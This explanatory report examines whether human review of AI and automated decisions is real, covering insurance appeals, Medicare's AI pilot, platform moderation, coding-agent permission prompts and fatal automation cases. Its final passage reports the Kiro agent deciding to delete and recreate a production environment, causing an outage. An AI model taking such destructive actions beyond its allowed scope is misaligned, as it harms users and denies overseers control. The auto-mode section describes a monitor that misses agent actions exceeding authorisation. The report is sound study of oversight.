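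The errors probably run in this direction because refusing a patent takes more work than granting one. To refuse, an examiner has to find and explain evidence that the invention is not new or has some other defect. An examiner who runs out of time before finding any has no grounds to refuse. Reviewers of AI decisions could face the same imbalance if they can approve an output with one click but must write a justification to change it. An employer could require equally detailed reasons for both, though every review would then take longer.

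### When overrides help

Overrides tend to help when the reviewer has relevant information the machine lacks. The Allegheny workers had information from the call and the correct records, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial knew what had changed in a family. Even in mammography, where the reader and the machine look at the same images, about a quarter of the recalls among MASAI's lower-risk scans followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Most of the judges also had information the algorithm lacked, but many seem to have given weight to details that did not predict defendants' behavior.

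Feedback can teach reviewers which details matter. A radiologist who recalls a woman for more tests can learn from the results whether the suspicion was right. The feedback judges get is much more one-sided. A judge may read in the newspaper that a released defendant committed a serious crime, but won't learn that a detained defendant would have behaved well. Over years, this could make judges more cautious without making them more accurate.

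It also helps if reviewers can form their own view. PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan, so there were two independent opinions to compare. The English records suggest that seeing a colleague's suspicion makes a second reader more likely to share it. But complete separation is not always necessary. The teams in Grimon and Mills's study used the score while discussing a case and still departed from it, perhaps because several people were contributing other information.

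These explanations come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and no trial has varied all three conditions separately. An organisation can still use them to decide where to assign reviewers. For example, a caseworker who can phone the family is more likely to improve on a score than one who sees only the figures used to calculate it.

### The outcomes nobody sees

The problem with judging bail decisions also affects other kinds of review. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts, and some of the women whose scans were flagged may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years, but some uncertainty will remain. A cancer that appears two years later may have been too small to see on the original scan, and one that never causes symptoms may never be diagnosed.

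Child protection agencies usually learn much more about the families they investigate than about those they do not. An algorithm trained on their records may overlook the same families the agency overlooked, and a reviewer who disagrees with it may look wrong only because nobody investigated the family. Hospital records reduce the problem, but they miss neglect that never leads to an admission.

An agency could learn more by investigating a random sample of families who have low scores and whom staff also consider low-risk. This would reveal errors that the score and the staff share, which counting overrides cannot do. It would also send investigators to families they have no particular reason to suspect, so the sample should be small and the visits as unintrusive as possible. Courts have less room to experiment. They can release some defendants whom a judge would narrowly have detained,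 but they cannot responsibly release people at random when there is strong evidence that they are dangerous.

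## Records of appeals and approvals in working systems

Organisations rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided a case differently, but most record what their reviewers did. For example, an insurer can count how many refusals patients appealed and how many it reversed, and a software company can count how often users approved an AI agent's requests. Most of these records give only an overturn rate, which depends on how often the AI is wrong, how carefully the reviewer looks, and which cases reach the reviewer.

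### How to read an overturn rate

Suppose three insurers each use AI to refuse 1,000 claims, and some of the patients appeal to a human reviewer.

| Insurer | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Wrong refusals among the appeals | Refusals reversed | Overturn rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10 |
| B | 400 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 10% | 390 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 11 |

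Insurers A and B have the same low overturn rate. A has an accurate AI and careful reviewers, while B's AI is wrong 40% of the time and its reviewers miss seven of every eight mistakes in the cases they review. C's AI is as accurate as A's, but C has the highest overturn rate because its patients appeal only when the mistake is obvious. A regulator who investigated the insurer with the highest rate would choose C and overlook B.

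In California, the same company reviews two kinds of medical appeal, with very different results. Maximus overturned 10.2% of the treatment refusals it reviewed for injured workers in 2025 (California Department of Industrial Relations, *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025*, 2026). It also reviews refusals by ordinary health plans (Mapile, *Notice of Rate Changes for Independent Medical Reviews*, 2025). The state's health plan regulator, the DMHC, reports that about 73% of those appeals ended with the patient getting the treatment.

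Injured workers and health plan members request different treatments, and reviewers judge the workers' cases mainly by the state's own treatment guidelines, so Maximus is probably not seven times as strict with workers. The 73% may also include cases in which the health plan reversed its denial before a reviewer ruled.

### Who appeals to Medicare's private insurers

Private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, publish some of the largest appeal records. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that the plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans reversed 80.7% of those at least in part.

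Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total, and more than 3.6 million refusals were never appealed. Although about four-fifths of appeals succeeded, the same share of the unappealed refusals was not necessarily wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and KFF notes that some appeals succeed because the first request lacked a document.

A random sample gives a better estimate. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) randomly selected 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. Coding experts examined all of them, and doctors examined some. The report estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some plans had applied extra conditions, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more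 documents when the patient's records already contained enough evidence.

If the same share applied in 2024, the plans wrongly refused about 530,000 requests, more than appeals reversed. Some of the reversed refusals were probably not among those 530,000, because the appeals succeeded on new documents. The 13% figure is much lower than the overturn rate, but it covers all refusals, not just the contested ones.

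Overturn rates also vary by type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for short stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those.

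A contractor called naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. The Medicare Rights Center, a patients' group, cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth uses AI to examine people's care needs. naviHealth's parent company, UnitedHealth, reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

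These numbers are weak evidence against the AI in particular. If patients appealed naviHealth's refusals about as often as other refusals, insurers reversed roughly 92% of the other refusals that were appealed, which is nearly as bad. The numbers are much stronger evidence that something was wrong with the first decisions, whether a person or an AI made them.

Insurers may also reverse their refusals for strategic reasons. If a plan upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an outside reviewer, and the plan's public quality rating drops if that reviewer overturns the refusal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers that expect few appeals may prefer to reverse the refusals patients contest.

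That incentive applies to every kind of care, yet insurers reversed only 43% of appealed refusals for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term care hospitals. Cost may explain part of the difference. Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, pays an average of $16,000 for a nursing facility stay and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital stay, so reversing a refusal costs less for a nursing facility stay.

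The latest figures, for 2025, also fit the idea that outside review matters. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private plans under Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld refusals to an outside reviewer. The 67% is not evidence of an improvement on 2024, because it covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

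The 2024 federal regulation behind these figures requires insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of refusals may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna did this for some routine tests and treatments. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved procedures and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches, refusing more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

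Doctors spent about 100 hours in total on 300,000 reviews, or about 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, and one doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse fifty claims. The software involved was a simple matching system rather than modern AI, but the review problem is the same.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already had the treatment. Patients could still receive a bill for several hundred dollars.

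Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. Few people would contest a bill of that size, and a Cigna document estimated that only 5% would appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test had just found one. An outside doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. The rate at which Cigna's own doctors overturned refusals would not have revealed this mistake, because the second Cigna doctor had upheld it.

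Reading the files would have taken far longer. Cigna's internal targets allowed four minutes for each request for approval before treatment, according to a later ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. At that rate, the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or more than 60 doctors working full-time for two months. Some Cigna doctors said even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

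The courts have not settled whether this was lawful. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let part of a lawsuit proceed, partly because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026).

### Reserving refusals for clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is meant to prevent this kind of automation. Health insurers may use AI to help assess requests, but only a doctor or another licensed professional may refuse, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must be competent to evaluate the specific clinical issue. The AI must also take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of people.

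Like the doctors who hear Medicare appeals, these clinicians are peer reviewers but may work for the insurer. The law sets no minimum time per case. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes slightly further by requiring a medical director to review each refusal individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Both laws let software approve a request alone but require a refusal to go to a clinician. This makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, and it saves clinicians' time because Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 90% of requests. But it also gives insurers that are short of clinicians a reason to approve doubtful requests, and clinicians will not see unnecessary or harmful treatments that the software approves.

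### Medicare's AI pilot

Traditional Medicare rarely required approval in advance until January 2026, when a pilot called WISeR began in six states. Under the pilot, private companies check requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain, and the government encourages them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a clinician must review every refusal and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

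The companies otherwise earn a share of the savings. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, calculates that share from the amount it would have paid, then adjusts it for the company's accuracy and speed. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. Losing the fee after a successful appeal is a stronger penalty, but it works only if patients appeal.

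The early records are hard to interpret. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was finished, so its approval rate from that period can't be used to evaluate its AI or its clinicians.

In February, CMS found that the contractor Zyter had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors in Arizona. A patient who gets no letter may not know there is a decision to appeal, so a company could have few appeals because of an administrative failure. Zyter told CMS that the problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews.

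In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first, and the share rose to 84% after doctors reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the *Washington Post*. The doctors approved about 58% of the requests they reviewed, so they were evidently not just confirming the first result. Either the first check was too strict or many requests arrived incomplete, but the percentages do not show which.

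The pilot's largest measured effect was a drop in the use of services, which overturn rates would not show. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a comparison of patients in the six pilot states with patients elsewhere. In the first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services.

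Some of that drop comes from refusals and delays, but some doctors may have stopped making requests, which would leave no refusal to appeal or overturn. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The drop was smaller in the second three months, perhaps because doctors were learning how to get requests approved.

In June, members of Congress asked CMS for data that would help explain these results (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Their letter requested the appeal and overturn rates, the share of reviewing doctors who had the same specialty as the treating doctor, and how often a conversation between the two doctors changed the result. Doctors had reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule such a conversation, which then happened a week or more later. If arranging a peer review takes that much work, many doctors will give up, and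 the cases that are reviewed will again be an unusual sample.

### Appeals against online platforms

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to appeal, free of charge, when a platform removes their post or suspends their account. People who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up. Small companies are generally exempt.

Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and a platform may not decide them by automated means alone. The article sets no minimum for how much of the work a person must do. A platform could have software recommend an answer to each complaint and an employee confirm it. How fully this complied would depend on whether the employee looked at the post.

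According to European Commission figures from early 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems since 2024, and the platforms had reversed almost 50 million, or 30%. This rate is much lower than the one in Medicare Advantage, but it isn't evidence that platforms' first decisions are more accurate. More people with weak cases appeal when it takes only a few seconds. Reversing a removal also costs a platform almost nothing, while an insurer that reverses a denial has to pay for the treatment.

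Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and have relevant expertise. The bodies normally have 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform usually covers the body's fee.

The Commission reports that these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are very few compared with the millions of internal appeals, and people who pursue a second appeal probably have stronger cases than those who stop at the first.

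Some of these reversals also have nothing to do with the post. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in September 2025 that it had overturned platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 cases. That figure included default decisions, made in the user's favour when the platform had failed to send the disputed content. These penalise a platform for not cooperating, but do not show whether its moderators were right.

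The outside dispute bodies cannot force a platform to follow their decisions. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it can leave the post down, so these bodies advise rather than review in the sense used here. A useful record would show how many posts platforms restored after a decision against them.

Meta created its Oversight Board and funds it through a trust. The company has agreed to carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. An ordinary case can take 90 days. The board aims to decide urgent cases within 30 days and can do so in as little as 48 hours.

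The board first used this expedited procedure in December 2023, for two videos from the war between Israel and Hamas. One showed the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, and the other a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. After the attacks of 7 October, Meta had made its automated tools quicker to remove violent content. In the hospital case, software removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, and no person reviewed either decision.

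The board overturned both removals 12 days after announcing the cases. Meta had already restored the videos, with warning screens, after the board selected them for review. Selecting a case was therefore enough to make Meta reconsider, an effect that a count of the board's rulings would not show. Twelve days is fast for an expert panel, but the hospital video had been posted in November, and people could not see it during some of the most intense weeks of the fighting.

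### Permission requests from AI agents

AI agents that write software produce another kind of record. Many of them ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, so the user carries out prior review many times an hour.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic took this as a sign that people stop paying close attention after enough prompts. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone does not prove it. Similarly, the 95% rate at which Spanish police agreed with Viogén does not by itself prove that the officers were inattentive.

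Asking for approval takes up a lot of the user's attention. A user who receives 100 requests refuses seven and approves 93, and the approvals don't change what the agent does. If each answer takes 10 seconds, the interruptions add up to more than 15 minutes. The agent may also sit idle whenever the user is away.

Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

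One explanation is that experienced users move from reviewing actions beforehand to supervising the agent as it works. This saves time, but it works only if they notice a problem before the agent does something irreversible. However, the comparison is partly between different people. Those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident programmers from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption also does not necessarily mean that the agent had made a mistake.

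Developers have responded by having agents ask for permission less often. One way is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can reach only certain files and websites. The agent can work there without asking because its mistakes can do only limited damage. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

Software can also approve some actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's project without asking. A second AI model checks riskier actions, such as running commands that affect other systems. If it blocks one, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user to decide. People therefore see fewer requests, and those they see are more likely to need thought.

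The checking model receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it has to evaluate the actions themselves. Similarly, a second radiologist may read a scan without seeing the first one's verdict. The two models are still not fully independent, because both come from the same company and may miss the same problems.

Anthropic tested how often the check makes mistakes, which approval rates do not show. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. Anthropic did not publish a comparable rate for people answering the same requests, so these results do not show whether the check is better or worse than a typical user. The company advises against using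 the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Telling a review from a formality

An organisation can't tell from outcomes alone whether its reviewers are properly examining the decisions. To find out, it can also plant errors, time the reviews, repeat some of them blind, and record the reviewers' reasons.

An insurer can measure its clinicians' catch rate directly by planting seeded errors, which are old refusals that several outside doctors agree were wrong. It could mix them into the clinicians' work at a rate of one in every 100 cases. Twenty clinicians who each handle 45 cases a day would together see 50 of these within six days. If they caught 40, the team's catch rate would be 80%, with a plausible range of roughly 66% to 90%. The insurer should also plant correct refusals, or it will reward clinicians for reversing everything.

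The planted cases have to look ordinary, because clinicians who recognise a test will be more careful than usual and obvious errors will make the team look better than it is. The insurer also has to remove the planted cases before they affect a patient. A developer could similarly test approvals for an AI agent by occasionally showing users who have agreed to such tests a harmless request that exceeds their instructions.

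Time per case can show that a review was a formality, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a longer time doesn't prove that a real review took place, because a doctor may leave a file open for four minutes while away from the desk. Averages can also mislead. If half of the reviews take 10 seconds and the other half take nearly 8 minutes, the average is four minutes. A manager should therefore look at the fastest reviews and check whether review time increases with the length and difficulty of the file.

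Blind re-review finds errors that nobody appealed. A fresh reviewer examines a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict. The inspector general's study of Medicare Advantage refusals used a similar method, though it is unclear from the summary whether the experts worked blind. The sample should include approvals as well as refusals, because few patients complain about receiving treatment they did not need.

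Two good doctors will sometimes disagree, so some cases should go to two fresh reviewers. If the fresh reviewers disagree with each other in 8% of cases and with the original reviewer in 10%, the original review was probably about as good as theirs. If they disagree with the original reviewer in 30% of cases, the organisation should find out why. The extra reviews take expert time, but a few hundred cases a year can reveal a large problem.

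Colorado's draft rules required logged reasons. These are most useful alongside an automatic record of what the reviewer opened, because an auditor can compare the two. The same sentence in thousands of refusals suggests that nobody considered the individual patients. A well-written reason is weaker evidence of a good decision, because the explanations in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment were about as good when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

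Reviewers may also adapt to whatever their employer measures. If their pay depends on spending four minutes on each case, some will leave files open until four minutes have passed, and if it depends on disagreeing with the AI, some will reverse correct decisions. Checks that use seeded errors or blind re-review are harder to pass without doing the work, as long as reviewers cannot tell which cases will be checked.

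## Case reports: decisions that left minutes or seconds

Approval logs rarely record what a reviewer could see when deciding, but accident inquiries sometimes do. The three oldest cases, from 1983, 2003 and 2012, involved automation that followed rules written by engineers, while the later ones involved systems that had learned from data. In all of them, someone had little time, or took little time, to check whether a machine's conclusion was right.

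### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to a British military inquiry. Their screen used icons to represent the computer's conclusions, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends aircraft a coded request to identify themselves, and it received no valid reply from the Tornado. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of other air traffic.

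Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The British inquiry concluded that the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a real missile of that type would have been heading for the crew's own radar, so waiting would also have put them at risk.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, making nearly a third of all alarms false. A crew trained mainly for missile attacks would have little reason to expect so many.

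Training had made this worse. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted in a briefing that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. The identification signals had also performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed them.

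The board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. The other changes matter because an extra approval button would not help a crew that could see only the same wrong icon. The board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The automation had done well against real missiles. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, so a slower procedure might have saved three airmen but also let a missile through.

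### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the warning. A missile would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need most of that time to decide on a response, so he had only minutes to report whether the warning was real.

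Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. In interviews with *The Washington Post* in 1999 and the BBC in 2013, he said he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the warning system, which was new and which he knew well as an engineer. Other operators told him they had seen no missiles, although the protocol required him to rely on the computer. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

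Unlike the Patriot crew, Petrov had evidence independent of the computer's classification, and he knew enough about the system to doubt it. His answer also left some room for correction. If he was wrong, ground radars would detect the missiles minutes later, whereas a false confirmation might have led to a launch that nobody could recall.

But one good decision doesn't show how reliable his reasoning was. He told the BBC he had never been sure, and the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. He was also not the last safeguard, because his superiors and the political leaders would still have had to order a response. The army later reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm, which gave other officers little encouragement to follow his example.

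### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, traces the loss to the installation of new trading software. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers, which still had an old, defective function. When customers' orders reached that server, it kept buying and selling shares without registering that the orders had already been filled, and it made four million trades from 212 orders.

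Knight had an earlier warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from. The technicians then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

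Knight's technology staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. It would have been better to disconnect the system from the market first. That would have interrupted customers' orders, but if the loss accumulated evenly, disconnecting after ten minutes would have avoided more than three-quarters of it. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when its technology staff should disconnect the system.

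The SEC also found that no second technician had checked the installation, and that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. A second technician would have been reviewing a colleague's work rather than the machine's trades, and could have done so before the market opened. The check would have worked only if the second technician had looked at all eight servers, instead of confirming that the colleague had completed the task.

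### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Unlike the older systems, Lavender uses machine learning. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), it scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers reportedly set the score above which someone becomes a target. Lavender appears to start with people the army already suspects and look for others with similar characteristics, which may include belonging to the same chat group or repeatedly changing phones.

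Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which quotes the +972 investigation, reports that one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence. The armed groups' fighters are men, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But this check would miss every man the system had wrongly marked, for example because he had inherited a militant's phone.

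According to +972, the army had stopped requiring more thorough checks after a review of several hundred names found about 90% were correct. Even if that figure was accurate, about one in ten people marked was not a militant, and the 20-second check could catch few of these errors.

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the army denied using AI to designate people as targets. The Independent's *Israel reportedly used ‘Lavender’ AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets* quotes an army statement that an analyst must independently examine each target. The army has also described a tool of this kind as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

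*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) compares the two accounts and finds them partly consistent. An army can require an independent examination, and an officer can complete it in 20 seconds. However, the officers spoke anonymously, and Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. The evidence therefore gives stronger support for concern about some officers' reviews than for an estimate of how all the reviews worked.

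The army could have spent hours or days establishing whether a suspect was a militant before it had to decide whether to strike. The decision to strike can be urgent, because the suspect may be at a known address only briefly. But the 20 seconds, if they are typical, did not come from a deadline like the one the Patriot crew faced.

### The Minab school and AI-assisted targeting in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 157, a UN mission's figure, to at least 175. According to Michigan Public (2026), a US official told reporters that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault.

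American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Anthropic's Claude model was part of the system and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

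The error seems to have begun with outdated US databases, which still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the strike's planners missed the analyst's note, partly because the military's systems were not connected.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information identified the school. Reviewers who saw only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt the target.

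Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. Both accounts can be true if the software proposed the site and a person approved it. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the public does not know how long anyone examined this target or what was on their screen.

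Careful review of so many targets would probably have been difficult. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have less than a minute and a half for each, while ten people working without a break would have about 14 minutes. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command, which runs the campaign, has cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one. That team was not the only check on targets, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Because a school building stays in one place, they could also have compared new and old satellite images of it before the war.

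Deadly mistakes of this kind happened before Maven. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and, in 2021, civilians who had been misidentified. The Pentagon started a programme in 2022 to learn from such cases, with measures such as real-time maps of where civilians were. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

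AI can still add to the danger by producing targets faster than people can check them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this warning from a Washington hearing in September. There is little evidence that AI makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia, where civilian harm increased after the system arrived. That does not prove that Maven caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

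The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added public information to the process and strengthened the rules for rechecking targets before a strike. The last two changes are promising because they bring in newer, separate evidence. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases, so a second check that uses the same outdated entry could repeat the mistake.

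### What Washington and Beijing said in November

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

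A written agreement in these words would still have allowed the strike on Minab, if the Pentagon is right that a commander approved it. The Patriot crews were also involved in their decisions. A more useful commitment would specify how recent the evidence must be, what the reviewer must examine, and how many targets one person may approve in an hour. Neither government would easily let the other verify these limits during a war, but each could adopt them for its own forces.

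### Robotaxis in a power cut

A cautious default can also become hazardous when a reviewer responds late. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. These staff can view a car's surroundings through its cameras and answer its queries.

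Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the power cut also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

If an unsure car gets no answer from a reviewer in time, stopping is usually a sensible default, because a stationary car is less likely to hit anyone. But a car stopped in a junction without working lights can block a bus or an ambulance, and the harm increases with each minute and each additional car. The safest action therefore depends on where the car would stop and how many other cars have stopped there.

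The earlier queueing formula applies to a team with a steady workload, but a surge can overwhelm a team that is idle for most of the day. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. If 60 requests a minute arrive for ten minutes, 200 will be waiting at the end, and the next car will wait five minutes.

The surge was partly predictable, because in a power cut every car in the area faces the same decision. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new and would adapt them to its current size. It planned to tell the cars about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer requests. This reduces the staff's workload, but it also removes a check at junctions where a car may have misjudged the traffic. Waymo could keep that check for unusual junctions and let one person approve a general rule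 for the rest.

### An AI agent deletes its environment

In December 2025, a coding agent called Kiro was involved in a 13-hour interruption, in one Amazon Web Services region, to a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had decided to delete the tool's environment and recreate it. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

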